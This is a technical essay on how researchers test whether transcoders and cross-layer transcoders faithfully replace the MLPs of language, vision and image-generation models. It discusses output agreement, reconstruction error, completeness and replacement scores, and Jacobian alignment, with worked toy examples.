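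A score on a narrow task can expose faults that are hidden in the average loss over web text. Dunefsky and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The score was the probability the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the rest. With a transcoder in place of MLP 10, the model scored lower than the original. The researchers then kept only the transcoder features that varied most across the prompts. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and sets of fewer than 24 features did better than the same number of the MLP's own neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all the years about equally, made the score drop sharply. Prompts like these are rare on the web, so such a fault would hardly affect the general loss.

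### Replacing every MLP in a language model

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLPs of their 18-layer model at once, without error terms, and measured how often the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's. The share rose with the number of features, was higher for CLTs than for PLTs, and reached 50% for the largest CLT.

The researchers call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result. The same CLT had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the intact network's activations, so a replacement model can have errors that look modest at each layer and still make a different prediction on half of the prompts. The advantage of CLTs may come partly from their cross-layer decoders, which leave fewer steps at which errors can build up. If so, the CLT gains some of its output agreement by skipping steps that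 the network may perform.

The 50% figure applies to a filtered set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues randomly sampled prompts and target tokens from an open dataset of pretraining-style text, then kept only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. They wanted to exclude "boring" tokens, which almost any model would get right.

The limit on confidence very probably lowers the figure. If the original gives its top token a probability of 0.95, a replacement can distort the distribution a good deal and still rank that token first, whereas a small error can reverse two leading candidates at 0.45 and 0.40. The requirement that the original be right may work in the other direction, since it removes texts on which the original had little basis for its prediction and its top token was hard to reproduce. In an invented example of 100 tokens, the original predicts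 40 correctly and confidently, and the replacement agrees on 98% of these. The original predicts another 25 correctly but less confidently, with 50% agreement, and gets 35 wrong, with 40% agreement. Overall agreement is about 66%, but a test restricted to the 25 correct, less confident predictions would report 50%. The true unfiltered rate for the 18-layer model could be quite different from 66%, and its filtered rate of 50% does not measure agreement on ordinary text.

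Because the filter keeps only prompts on which the original's top token is the actual next token, the replacement's rate of agreement with the original equals its accuracy on these prompts. A separately trained language model that wasn't built to imitate the 18-layer model would also get some of them right. Its score would be a useful baseline for judging how much of the 50% reflects imitation. Prompts on which the original is wrong would also help, because it is harder to explain a shared mistake by general skill at predicting text.

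### An image generator

*DifFRACT* applies the test to FLUX.1[schnell], an image model that doesn't predict next tokens. The model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. It starts from random noise and runs the same network four times, removing some of the noise each time, so errors can compound across the four runs as well as across layers.

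FLUX has 19 blocks with separate MLPs for image and text, followed by 38 blocks that process the two together. Transcoders replaced both MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 MLPs in total. The other 41 blocks ran unchanged, as did all attention and normalisation. The researchers compared the final latents of the altered and original models before decoding, on 512 prompts and with no error terms added. The cosine similarity had a mean of 0.7839 and a median of 0.7960. The mean squared error per latent entry had a mean of 0.4786 and a median of 0.4313.

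A cosine similarity of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees between the two latents. This is hard to judge without a reference value, such as the similarity between two images that the original model makes from the same prompt with different starting noise, or the score after replacing the 32 MLPs with their average outputs. In the ten pairs of images the researchers show, the replacement keeps the overall composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differ. The researchers conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The test supports only the narrower claim that the model still makes broadly similar images for similar prompts when these 32 MLPs are replaced. Studying a circuit for a fine texture would be riskier than studying one for object placement, because the replacement reproduces textures less well.

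### Replacing only what training changed

Much higher agreement is possible when the transcoders have less to imitate. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied how training a model to reason at length changes its MLPs. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on long reasoning transcripts. At each of the 28 layers they kept the base model's MLP and added a transcoder, the adapter, that had to supply only the difference:

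$$\mathrm{MLP}_{base}^\ell(x) + T^\ell(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{target}^\ell(x).$$

Everything else, including attention, came from the target model. The adapters needed an average of only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer for each token.

The researchers sampled 5 million tokens of text from the target model and counted how often each of several models disagreed with it about the most likely next token. The important comparison is with a hybrid, the target model with the base model's MLPs and no adapters, because it shows how much agreement comes from the parts that both models share.

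| Model compared with the target | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapters (L0 of 0.1) | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapters (L0 of 10) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned to match the target | 8.5% |

Even the base model agrees with the target on about 61% of tokens, since many tokens are easy to predict. The last row estimates the best result achievable by changing the MLPs with the available training data, which differed from the data used to make the target. The hybrid's agreement is 20 percentage points below this estimate, and the densest adapters close 19.3 of those points. KL divergence follows the same pattern.

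These rates do not show that adapters are more faithful than the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues, which disagreed with its model on half of the prompts. Hu and colleagues did not filter out easy tokens. Their replacement also keeps all of the base model's original MLPs, whose computation remains as opaque as before. They also trained the adapters partly to minimise the KL divergence between the replacement's outputs and the base model's, whereas the CLT was trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. Good agreement on fresh text shows that the adapters learned to match the base model's outputs well, but it is less surprising than agreement from a transcoder that was not trained to match the final predictions.

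Training on final outputs also creates a risk that later adapters will learn to compensate for the errors of earlier ones. Hu and colleagues checked for this by replacing only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer of the target model. If the adapters had relied on one another's corrections, some of these partial replacements should have done worse than the full one. Instead, the KL divergence was always lower than under full replacement, and it fell steadily as more of the target's own layers were kept. This is some evidence that each adapter does roughly the job of its own layer. The researchers had also trained the adapters to work under partial replacement, by adding a "bridging" penalty on the divergence that results when activations from one model continue through the remaining layers of the other. Without the penalty, the error in the residual stream stayed low,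 but the divergence under partial replacement rose substantially.

They also let the models write out full solutions to problems from four mathematics and science benchmarks. This is harder than predicting the next token of a given text, because the replacement has to continue from its own earlier words, often for thousands of tokens. The answers stayed coherent and were about as long as the target's, from around 4,000 tokens on the easier MATH500 problems to 13,000 on AIME25, a competition set. The adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the target's accuracy gain over the base model. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly left a comparable gap, so the researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to the training data. Accuracy and length are coarse measures, because two models with the same accuracy can solve different problems, or reach the same answer through different written steps.

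### A match that holds by construction

A local replacement model matches the network on the prompt it was built for, however bad the transcoder is, because the stored errors add back whatever the transcoder misses. If a transcoder outputs zero on every input, the stored error is $e = y - 0 = y$, the whole MLP output. The outputs still match perfectly, although the graph contains no active features and traces everything to error nodes and input tokens. A match is therefore a check on the software and gives no evidence about the transcoders. *DifFRACT* reports mean cosine similarities between 0.9854 and 1.0000 for its local models, depending on which of the four runs the researchers replaced. Any difference from 1 comes from numerical rounding, which later runs can amplify.

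### From similar outputs to similar inputs

When a full replacement, without error terms, is tested on a fair sample of texts from some source, its rate of agreement with the network predicts about how often the two will agree on further texts from that source. This is useful to anyone who wants to use the replacement in the network's place, or to know how often a graph without error terms would lead to the right answer. The rate may not hold for another language, computer code or prompts designed to confuse the model. Because it is an average, it also does not identify the individual prompts on which the outputs will match.

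Disagreement between the models' predictions reveals more about their internals than agreement does. The two models share everything except their MLPs, so any difference in the predictions proves that some MLP output differs, though perhaps only slightly if the network gave two tokens nearly equal probability. Equal predictions don't prove that the MLP outputs match, because errors can cancel or have no effect on the prediction. They also can't be used to choose between a PLT and a CLT whose graphs show different paths to the same answer, as on the Copenhagen prompt.

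## Experiments that compare activations layer by layer

Errors that cancel before they reach the output can still be detected at the layers where they arise. To find them, researchers compare, over many tokens, each MLP output in the network with the transcoder's prediction of it. Most papers on transcoders report such a comparison, often as a single average over all layers.

### Whose activations the transcoder reads

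Experiments can make the comparison in two ways, which differ in the transcoder's input. For a PLT, reconstruction compares $y^\ell$ with $T^\ell(x^\ell)$, the transcoder's output on the intact network's activations. Free-running agreement compares $y^\ell$ with $T^\ell(\hat{x}^\ell)$, the transcoder's output when the replacement model runs on its own. For a CLT, the inputs differ in the same way at every layer its features read from. Activation agreement, as defined above, refers to the free-running comparison.

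A replacement that computed exactly what the network computes would score perfectly on both measurements. For an imperfect replacement, the difference between the two scores shows how badly errors compound, and it can depend on how the replacement was trained. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a network's own weight matrices into simple parts instead of training a substitute for each layer. On a four-layer language model, they found their method more robust to a mismatch between training and evaluation protocols than methods trained end to end (on the model's final outputs). A replacement that scores well on the measurement it was trained for may therefore not score well on the other.

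Ameisen and colleagues report reconstruction errors. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, at an L0 of 88. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235. CLTs had lower errors than PLTs, and both had much lower errors than the network's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. The researchers report that the freely running 18-layer replacement matched the original model's top token 50% of the time, but they do not give its error at each layer.

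The error depends partly on how sparse the researchers want the features to be. Ameisen and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty constant for the 18-layer model but raised it with the size of the CLT for Haiku, because L0 would otherwise have grown. The two models also differ in size and training, so the gap between 11.5% and 21.7% does not show that the method works half as well on the larger one.

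The size of a reported error also depends on how it is normalised. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports two measures for sparse modules that replace a chess model's MLPs and attention. The average length of the error vector was below 0.3 of the average length of the true output, and the explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, was above 0.6. One module could have both a length ratio of 0.3 and an explained variance of 0.6. Suppose every output vector has length 10 and every error has length 3. The ratio of lengths is 0.3, and the squared error is 9% of the squared length. If the average output vector accounts for 77.5 of the 100 units of squared length, only 22.5 units vary between tokens, and the FVU is 9/22.5, or 0.4. A paper could therefore report the error of this reconstruction as 9%, 30% or 40%, depending on the measure.

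*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) describes an open-source library for training CLTs and reports an explained variance of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. To save disk space, the library can store the network's activations as 8-bit integers, which introduces an error of 12.5%. A CLT trained on these copies learns slightly wrong targets, so a low error on the copies would overstate its fit to the network.

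### Cross-layer transcoders in vision models

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstruction quality at each layer and the effect of letting errors build up. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The CLIP models in this study also have a classification token, whose final vector represents the whole image. The model labels the image with the class name whose text vector is most similar to that vector.

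The researchers trained CLTs on three image datasets for two CLIP models with different patch sizes. Averaged over layers, the CLTs explained between 85% and 95% of the variance, usually more for the model with smaller patches. The explained variance also varied with depth. For the large-patch model on the CIFAR-100 dataset, the best CLT explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9 (of twelve, numbered 0 to 11). These figures measure reconstruction, since the CLTs take the original model's activations as input.

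In a second experiment, the researchers fed the CLT's outputs into the later layers. They report classification accuracy, which measures the final outputs but not the size of the drift inside the model. The table gives the large-patch model's accuracy when the same type of CLT replaced the MLP outputs for all tokens.

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
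| 10 to 11 | 61.20% | 43.10% | 80.58% |
| 7 to 11 | 62.08% | 43.10% | 80.44% |
| 3 to 11 | 54.84% | 41.34% | 75.36% |
| All | 51.12% | 39.12% | 68.90% |

On CIFAR-100, replacing layers 7 to 11 changed accuracy very little, although this range includes the hardest layers to reconstruct. Accuracy fell sharply when earlier layers were also replaced. An early error can grow through more layers, and it changes what later attention modules read from the patches. When the CLT replaced MLP outputs only for the classification token, accuracy stayed at 61.74% even with all twelve layers replaced. A layer's reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how much replacing that layer will change the model's predictions.

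The small gain to 62.08% means the replacement labelled some images differently from the original, so it is not evidence of closer agreement. PLTs also did slightly better than CLTs when they replaced every layer for all tokens, reaching 53.89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.10% on ImageNet-100. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better in their language model, so the advantage of CLTs in free-running use may not be general.

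### Matching the state after every step

Low error at every layer is still much better evidence about a mechanism than a correct final answer. Olah explains why with an analogy to sorting algorithms. Selection sort and insertion sort both turn the list 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3. On each pass, selection sort swaps the smallest remaining number into the next position, while insertion sort takes the next number and inserts it in order among those before it. After the first pass, selection sort has 1, 3, 2 in memory and insertion sort has 2, 3, 1, so someone who checks the memory after every pass will notice that the algorithms differ.

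A transcoder's activations are checked against the network's at every layer, so a deep network provides many chances to detect a wrong algorithm. Suppose the network computes its answer at layer 15. A set of PLTs that computed the answer at layer 3 and carried it forward would have the wrong activations in between, as would a set that did the same steps in a different order. If the activations match at every layer, the PLTs can differ from the network only within a layer, for example in which input directions their features read.

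This reasoning assumes that the states match exactly on all inputs. On the list 3, 1, 2, both sorting algorithms have 1, 3, 2 in memory after the first pass and 1, 2, 3 after the second, so a tester who had only this list would see identical states. Transcoders train on far more varied data, but the data are finite, and the average error can be low even when the error on rare inputs is high. If a network performs some computation on one token in 10,000 and the transcoder misses it entirely, the average FVU rises by only about 0.0001, provided the outputs on those tokens vary about as much as on others.

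Correlated inputs are a larger problem, because they allow a common computation to be wrong. In the earlier example of a transcoder that reads $q$ where the MLP reads $p$, the two directions always occurred together at equal strength. The match need not be perfect, though. If part of the MLP's output is proportional to the strength of $p$, and the two strengths have a correlation of $\rho$, the best linear prediction from $q$ leaves

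$$\mathrm{FVU} = 1 - \rho^2$$

of that output unexplained. At a correlation of 0.95, this is 0.0975. If the normalised error of Ameisen and colleagues is an FVU, the wrong direction would give a lower error here than their best CLT has on average. An average of 11.5% therefore leaves room for features that read the wrong direction, so long as its correlation with the right one is about 0.94 or more.

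The calculation gives no reason to think that the features of real transcoders do this. Training on reconstruction alone would favour $p$, which predicts the output better, but the sparsity penalty can favour $q$ if reading it lets the transcoder use fewer features. In a small network that Olah built to test this, sparsity led a transcoder to memorise a repeated input that the network processed like any other.

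CLTs weaken the argument further, because their features can write directly to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, while others write strongly all the way to the end of the model. The state after each layer can therefore be correct even if a feature has bypassed the steps in between, as in the small Boolean network mentioned earlier.

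In vision models, Chatzoudis and colleagues divided the CLT's reconstruction at each layer into the contributions of features from different source layers. For image patches, most of the reconstruction came from features at the same layer, but for the classification token it came from many layers. Several early layers contributed at least as much to the last layer's output for that token as the last layer's own features did. In the original model, early information can affect the last MLP only if it remains in the residual stream until that layer.

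The researchers call these attributions faithful based on an ablation. In the last layer's reconstruction for ImageNet-100, removing the source layer with the highest score lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, and keeping only the four highest-scoring source layers gave 80.56%. The ablation identifies which terms matter in the CLT's sum, but it cannot show that the vision model computes its output from the same terms, because it removed parts of the CLT and not of the vision model.

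*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Shabalin and Piotrowski, offers preliminary evidence that they may differ. In two open CLTs for language models, features that made more use of their cross-layer decoders were less similar to any single neuron of the original MLP, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. The evidence is indirect because a feature could describe a real combination of neurons without resembling any one of them.

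### Low error without relevance

Squared error gives more weight to large variations, whether or not later layers use them. For example, suppose an MLP has two independent outputs, with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers read only the second. A transcoder that predicts the first output perfectly and the second not at all has an FVU of 0.1, yet it loses everything this layer contributes to the network's predictions. A transcoder that does the reverse has an FVU of 0.9 but doesn't change those predictions.

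Something similar seems to happen in trained models, where pruned neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence despite having a higher FVU. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, and kept only the strongest few dozen on each token. They suspect that the uncorrected neurons did so badly on Gemma 3 4B because this model normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. They initialised the linear map that corrected the neurons as the identity and trained it for 10,000 steps on web text. The neurons also beat transcoders on KL divergence in other models. Adding a second linear map, applied directly to the layer's input, generally brought the neurons' FVU below that of the transcoders too, so the trade-off between the two measures comes from the simpler correction rather than from using neurons.

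The comparison also favours the neurons because their linear maps were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas the paper describes no such tuning for the transcoders. Transcoders with the same correction might have closed some of the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence that neurons are the better basis for a replacement model, but stronger evidence that lower activation error does not always mean lower prediction error.

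A transcoder feature may therefore lower the reconstruction error without mattering to the network's behaviour. Checking whether it matters takes a separate test, such as removing the feature's contribution and measuring the change in the predictions. A low KL divergence on web text also doesn't prove that the rest of the MLP's output is useless, because some of the variation that has no effect there could still matter on unusual inputs.

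### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The influence of one node on another along paths of any length is the corresponding entry of

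$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

For a graph with one output node $o$, the replacement score is the total influence of the input tokens on that output:

$$R = \sum_{s\ \text{a token}} B_{os} .$$

Only tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so all influence on the output begins at one or the other, and $1 - R$ is the share that begins at errors. The completeness score gives more partial credit. It averages, over the nodes $n$ that receive input, the share of that input that does not come directly from an error node:

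$$C = \frac{\sum_n w_n (1 - \epsilon_n)}{\sum_n w_n},$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the share of $n$'s input that comes from error nodes and $w_n$ is the node's influence on the output.

Suppose a token excites one feature, which excites a second, which promotes the output, and 20% of the input at each of the three steps comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, because 80% of every node's input is explained. The replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because it counts only paths that trace back to a token rather than to an error node.

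Ameisen and colleagues compare two example graphs of the 18-layer model's response to the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph built with a CLT has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, against 0.78 and 0.37 for the one built with PLTs. The researchers also plot average scores over 260 prompts, and there too, moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change in method.

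In the example, the two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same share of the input at each node, but their replacement scores differ. Shorter paths in the CLT graph could explain most of this difference. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. If paths on the telephone prompt were about as long, the simple chain above would predict replacement scores of $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported ones. This rough calculation suggests that a CLT can score higher because its paths have fewer steps, which can also make its causal structure differ from the network's.

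The scores also depend on how much of the graph researchers keep, since pruned nodes can count as errors. For another acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept at the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Both scores measure coverage within the replacement's own graph. A transcoder that reads $q$ instead of $p$ but makes no error on a prompt produces no error nodes for that prompt, so its graph scores 1 on both measures even though it attributes the output to the wrong cause. The scores also don't reliably track the other measures of fit. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs that leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that one family of transcoders, Google's Gemma Scope, had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons at practical levels of sparsity,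 although the corrected neurons did better on KL divergence.

Some omissions do not appear as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter itself and to a feature active on the tokens after it. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step worked through attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. Further experiments found three features for correct answers that played a crucial part. The missing step was not a reconstruction error, so it would not have lowered either score.

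## Comparisons of local gradients

A transcoder that reads direction $q$ where the MLP reads $p$ can have zero reconstruction error and a perfect replacement score, but its derivatives are wrong. Researchers can detect this by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's at inputs that the network produces on real text.

### The Jacobian as a sum over active units

Take a ReLU MLP in which neuron $i$ reads direction $w_i^{in}$, has bias $b_i$ and writes direction $w_i^{out}$:

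$$y = \sum_i w_i^{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{in}\cdot x + b_i).$$

A small change $\delta$ in the input changes an active neuron's activation by $w_i^{in}\cdot\delta$ and leaves an inactive neuron at zero. The output therefore changes by

$$\delta y = \Big[\sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i^{out}\left(w_i^{in}\right)^{\!\top}\Big]\,\delta ,$$

and the matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each term in it is an outer product, a matrix made from one output direction and one input direction. The same steps give the Jacobian of a transcoder whose feature $f$ has encoder $e_f$ and decoder $d_f$, with $A(x)$ for the set of active features:

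$$J_{TC}(x) = \sum_{f\in A(x)} d_f\, e_f^{\top} .$$

This also holds for JumpReLU features, because an active feature passes its preactivation on unchanged.

Many recent open models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. Its activation is $\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i = w_i^{gate}\cdot x$, $u_i = w_i^{up}\cdot x$ and $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. The product rule gives

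$$J_{MLP}(x) = \sum_i w_i^{down}\Big(\sigma'(g_i)\,u_i\,w_i^{gate} + \sigma(g_i)\,w_i^{up}\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

Each neuron still contributes one outer product, but the direction it reads now depends on the input.

A column of the Jacobian contains the derivative of every output coordinate with respect to one input coordinate. If the column is zero, small changes in that input don't affect the output on this text, but larger changes may. For example, an input that keeps a neuron well below its threshold has a zero derivative, even though removing the input would switch the neuron on.

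Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity defined earlier, has a useful form when both matrices are sums of outer products. The inner product of two outer products is the product of two dot products, so for a ReLU MLP

$$\cos(J_{TC}, J_{MLP}) = \frac{\sum_f \sum_i (d_f\cdot w_i^{out})(e_f\cdot w_i^{in})}{\|J_{TC}\|_F\,\|J_{MLP}\|_F},$$

where the sums run over active units and $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A feature that writes what a neuron writes but reads an orthogonal direction gets no credit for resembling that neuron. The square of the cosine is the share of the MLP's squared Jacobian that the transcoder's Jacobian reproduces after the best possible rescaling. An alignment of 0.3 therefore corresponds to 9%.

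*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and encourages the Jacobian between their units to be sparse, so that each output unit depends on only a few input units. The method doesn't replace the MLP, so its Jacobians don't test whether a replacement is faithful.

### A transcoder that memorises a repeated input

Olah built a toy model in which a transcoder gets the output right and the Jacobian wrong. The original layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate, which takes two ReLU neurons:

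$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each coordinate of a training input has a fixed probability of being nonzero, in which case its value is random between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on these inputs with a tanh sparsity penalty recovered the two neurons per coordinate almost exactly. Those trained with a penalty on the plain sum of activations used their spare capacity for duplicate features.

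Olah then made a fraction of the training inputs identical, all equal to the point $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The absolute-value layer treats this point like any other. But when $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that contributes

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, with learned constants $\lambda$ and $b$. It responds to $p$ and writes $p$. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. Otherwise the transcoder would have produced that output twice.

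Sparsity pressure explains the change. On $p$, the ordinary solution needs three active features and the datapoint feature does the job alone. The saving grows with the number of repetitions and with the strength of the penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two controlled whether datapoint features formed. To detect them, he compared a feature's contribution at $p$, written $y_f(p)$, with the best that a single coordinate could account for:

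$$m(f,p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(y_f(p)\cdot\hat p - \max_{j\le 3}\, y_f(p)\cdot u_j\Big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the unit vector along $p$ and $u_j$ is the unit vector of coordinate $j$. A feature that writes $p$ scores $\sqrt3 - 1 \approx 0.73$. A feature that writes only the first coordinate scores 0.

A simplified version has three coordinates, $p = (1,1,1)$, and a transcoder with the single feature

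$$T(x) = p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2).$$

At $x = p$ the dot product is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is $(1,1,1)$, which is correct. The Jacobians at this point are

$$J_{abs} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_T = p\,p^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and their cosine similarity is $3/(\sqrt3\cdot 3)\approx 0.58$. In the original layer each output depends on its own input. In the transcoder each output depends on all three inputs, and an attribution graph would credit them equally. The mistake shows in the outputs when one input changes: at $(1,1,0)$ the dot product is 2, the feature is silent, and the transcoder returns zero instead of $(1,1,0)$.

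Ordinary training data would seldom expose this feature. Even when all three coordinates are nonzero, their sum exceeds 2 for only about 1 in 48 inputs. The transcoders Olah trained also kept their ordinary features, so they would have a smaller error at $(1,1,0)$ than this one.

Datapoint features are not always errors. Olah thinks language models very likely memorise some of their data, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for that data. The transcoder's output at $p$ is correct whether or not the original layer memorised $p$, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish the two cases. Comparing the Jacobians can, because the original layer's Jacobian at $p$ would be close to $p\,p^{\top}$ if the layer had memorised $p$ in this way.

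### Training a transcoder to match the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\|J_{MLP} - J_{TC}\|_F^2 .$$

The MLPs of Gemma 3 4B have inputs and outputs with 2,560 dimensions, so each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries, and there is a new one for every token. Olah avoids computing them in full by using random vectors. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ is the identity matrix, and for any matrix $M$

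$$\mathbb{E}_v\|Mv\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(M\,\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\,M^\top\big) = \|M\|_F^2 .$$

Each $Mv$ takes little compute because it needs only a derivative along one direction. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) had already used random projections in this way to fit networks to a function's derivatives as well as its values, and reported better generalisation, particularly with little data.

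The penalty removed the datapoint feature from the toy transcoder, but the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated. Olah describes all of this as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

Matching Jacobians is closely related to matching outputs on noisy inputs. Suppose the noise $\varepsilon$ has independent entries with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and is too small to switch any ReLU unit on or off. Then

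$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\|\mathrm{MLP}(x+\varepsilon) - \mathrm{TC}(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|J_{MLP} - J_{TC}\|_F^2 .$$

*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) showed that, for a network trained to copy another, penalizing differences between the two networks' Jacobians is equivalent to training the copy to match the original's outputs when small random noise is added to the inputs. The penalty therefore encourages both networks to respond in the same way to small input changes in every direction.

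Most of these directions may be irrelevant because the network may never use them. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a surface of much lower dimension, so random noise mostly points away from the data and the student learns little from it. The paper builds its perturbations from the teacher's Jacobian instead. If an MLP's inputs varied in only 100 of their 2,560 dimensions, a random vector would have on average 4% of its squared length in those 100. Random perturbations are therefore an inefficient way to copy a network's ordinary behaviour. Directions absent from the data are more useful for testing mechanism, because they can separate $p$ from $q$ where the reconstruction error cannot.

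A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism, so high alignment is weaker evidence when researchers have trained for it directly. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call a similar problem gradient masking. Olah observed that transcoders can form features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature is barely active, so it adds little to the output or to a penalty on the sum of activations, but it contributes a large outer product to the Jacobian. The tanh penalty reduces the problem because it comes closer to counting active features. Researchers could also penalise the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is $\|d_f\|\,\|e_f\|$.

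### Alignment in language models

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared the Jacobians of trained replacements with those of the 18-layer model's MLPs. They tested transcoders against a new kind of layer, the sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT):

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x ,$$

where $\phi$ is an activation function. An active transcoder feature writes in one fixed direction, whereas an active MOLT unit applies a whole matrix $U_tV_t$ to the input. At equal L0, the MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian alignment. The transcoders' alignment appeared to fall as they grew, although larger transcoders usually reconstruct activations better.

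The researchers attribute the MOLTs' advantage to rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix can respond. An outer product has rank 1, so a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 50. If the MLP's Jacobian has singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly it responds along its main directions, no matrix of rank $k$ can have a cosine similarity with it above

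$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}} .$$

With 1,000 equal singular values, 50 active features could reach at most 0.22, but they could come close to 1 if a few values were large and the rest tiny. Comparing at equal L0 favours MOLTs, because one active unit can have the same rank as hundreds of features combined. Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku with transforms of rank 32 to 512. They also found it harder to interpret what a transform does than to interpret when it is active.

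In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured alignment for the Gemma Scope transcoders on 64 web texts of 128 tokens each. Alignment was about 0.3 on Gemma 3 4B. They also computed the rank ceiling and the alignment of the MLP's own neurons, pruned on each token to match the transcoder's number of active features. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models they tested, the pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, closing most of the gap to the ceiling. The rank limit therefore accounts for much of the gap between 0.3 and 1, but transcoders still score lower than the same number of units can.

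They report reconstruction error and alignment for four transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Two are from Gemma Scope. The other two are their own and use TopK, an activation rule that keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token.

| Transcoder | Active features per token | FVU | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, sparser | 47 | 0.156 | 0.202 |
| Gemma Scope, denser | 154 | 0.106 | 0.296 |
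| TopK, $k=32$ | 32 | 0.195 | 0.225 |
| TopK, $k=64$ | 64 | 0.166 | 0.276 |

The FVUs are comparable only within each pair, because the Gemma Scope transcoders predict the MLP's output after a normalisation step. These transcoders explain 80–90% of the variance in the outputs but reproduce only 4–9% of the squared Jacobian, partly because FVU depends only on inputs that occur, whereas the Jacobian gives equal weight to every input direction.

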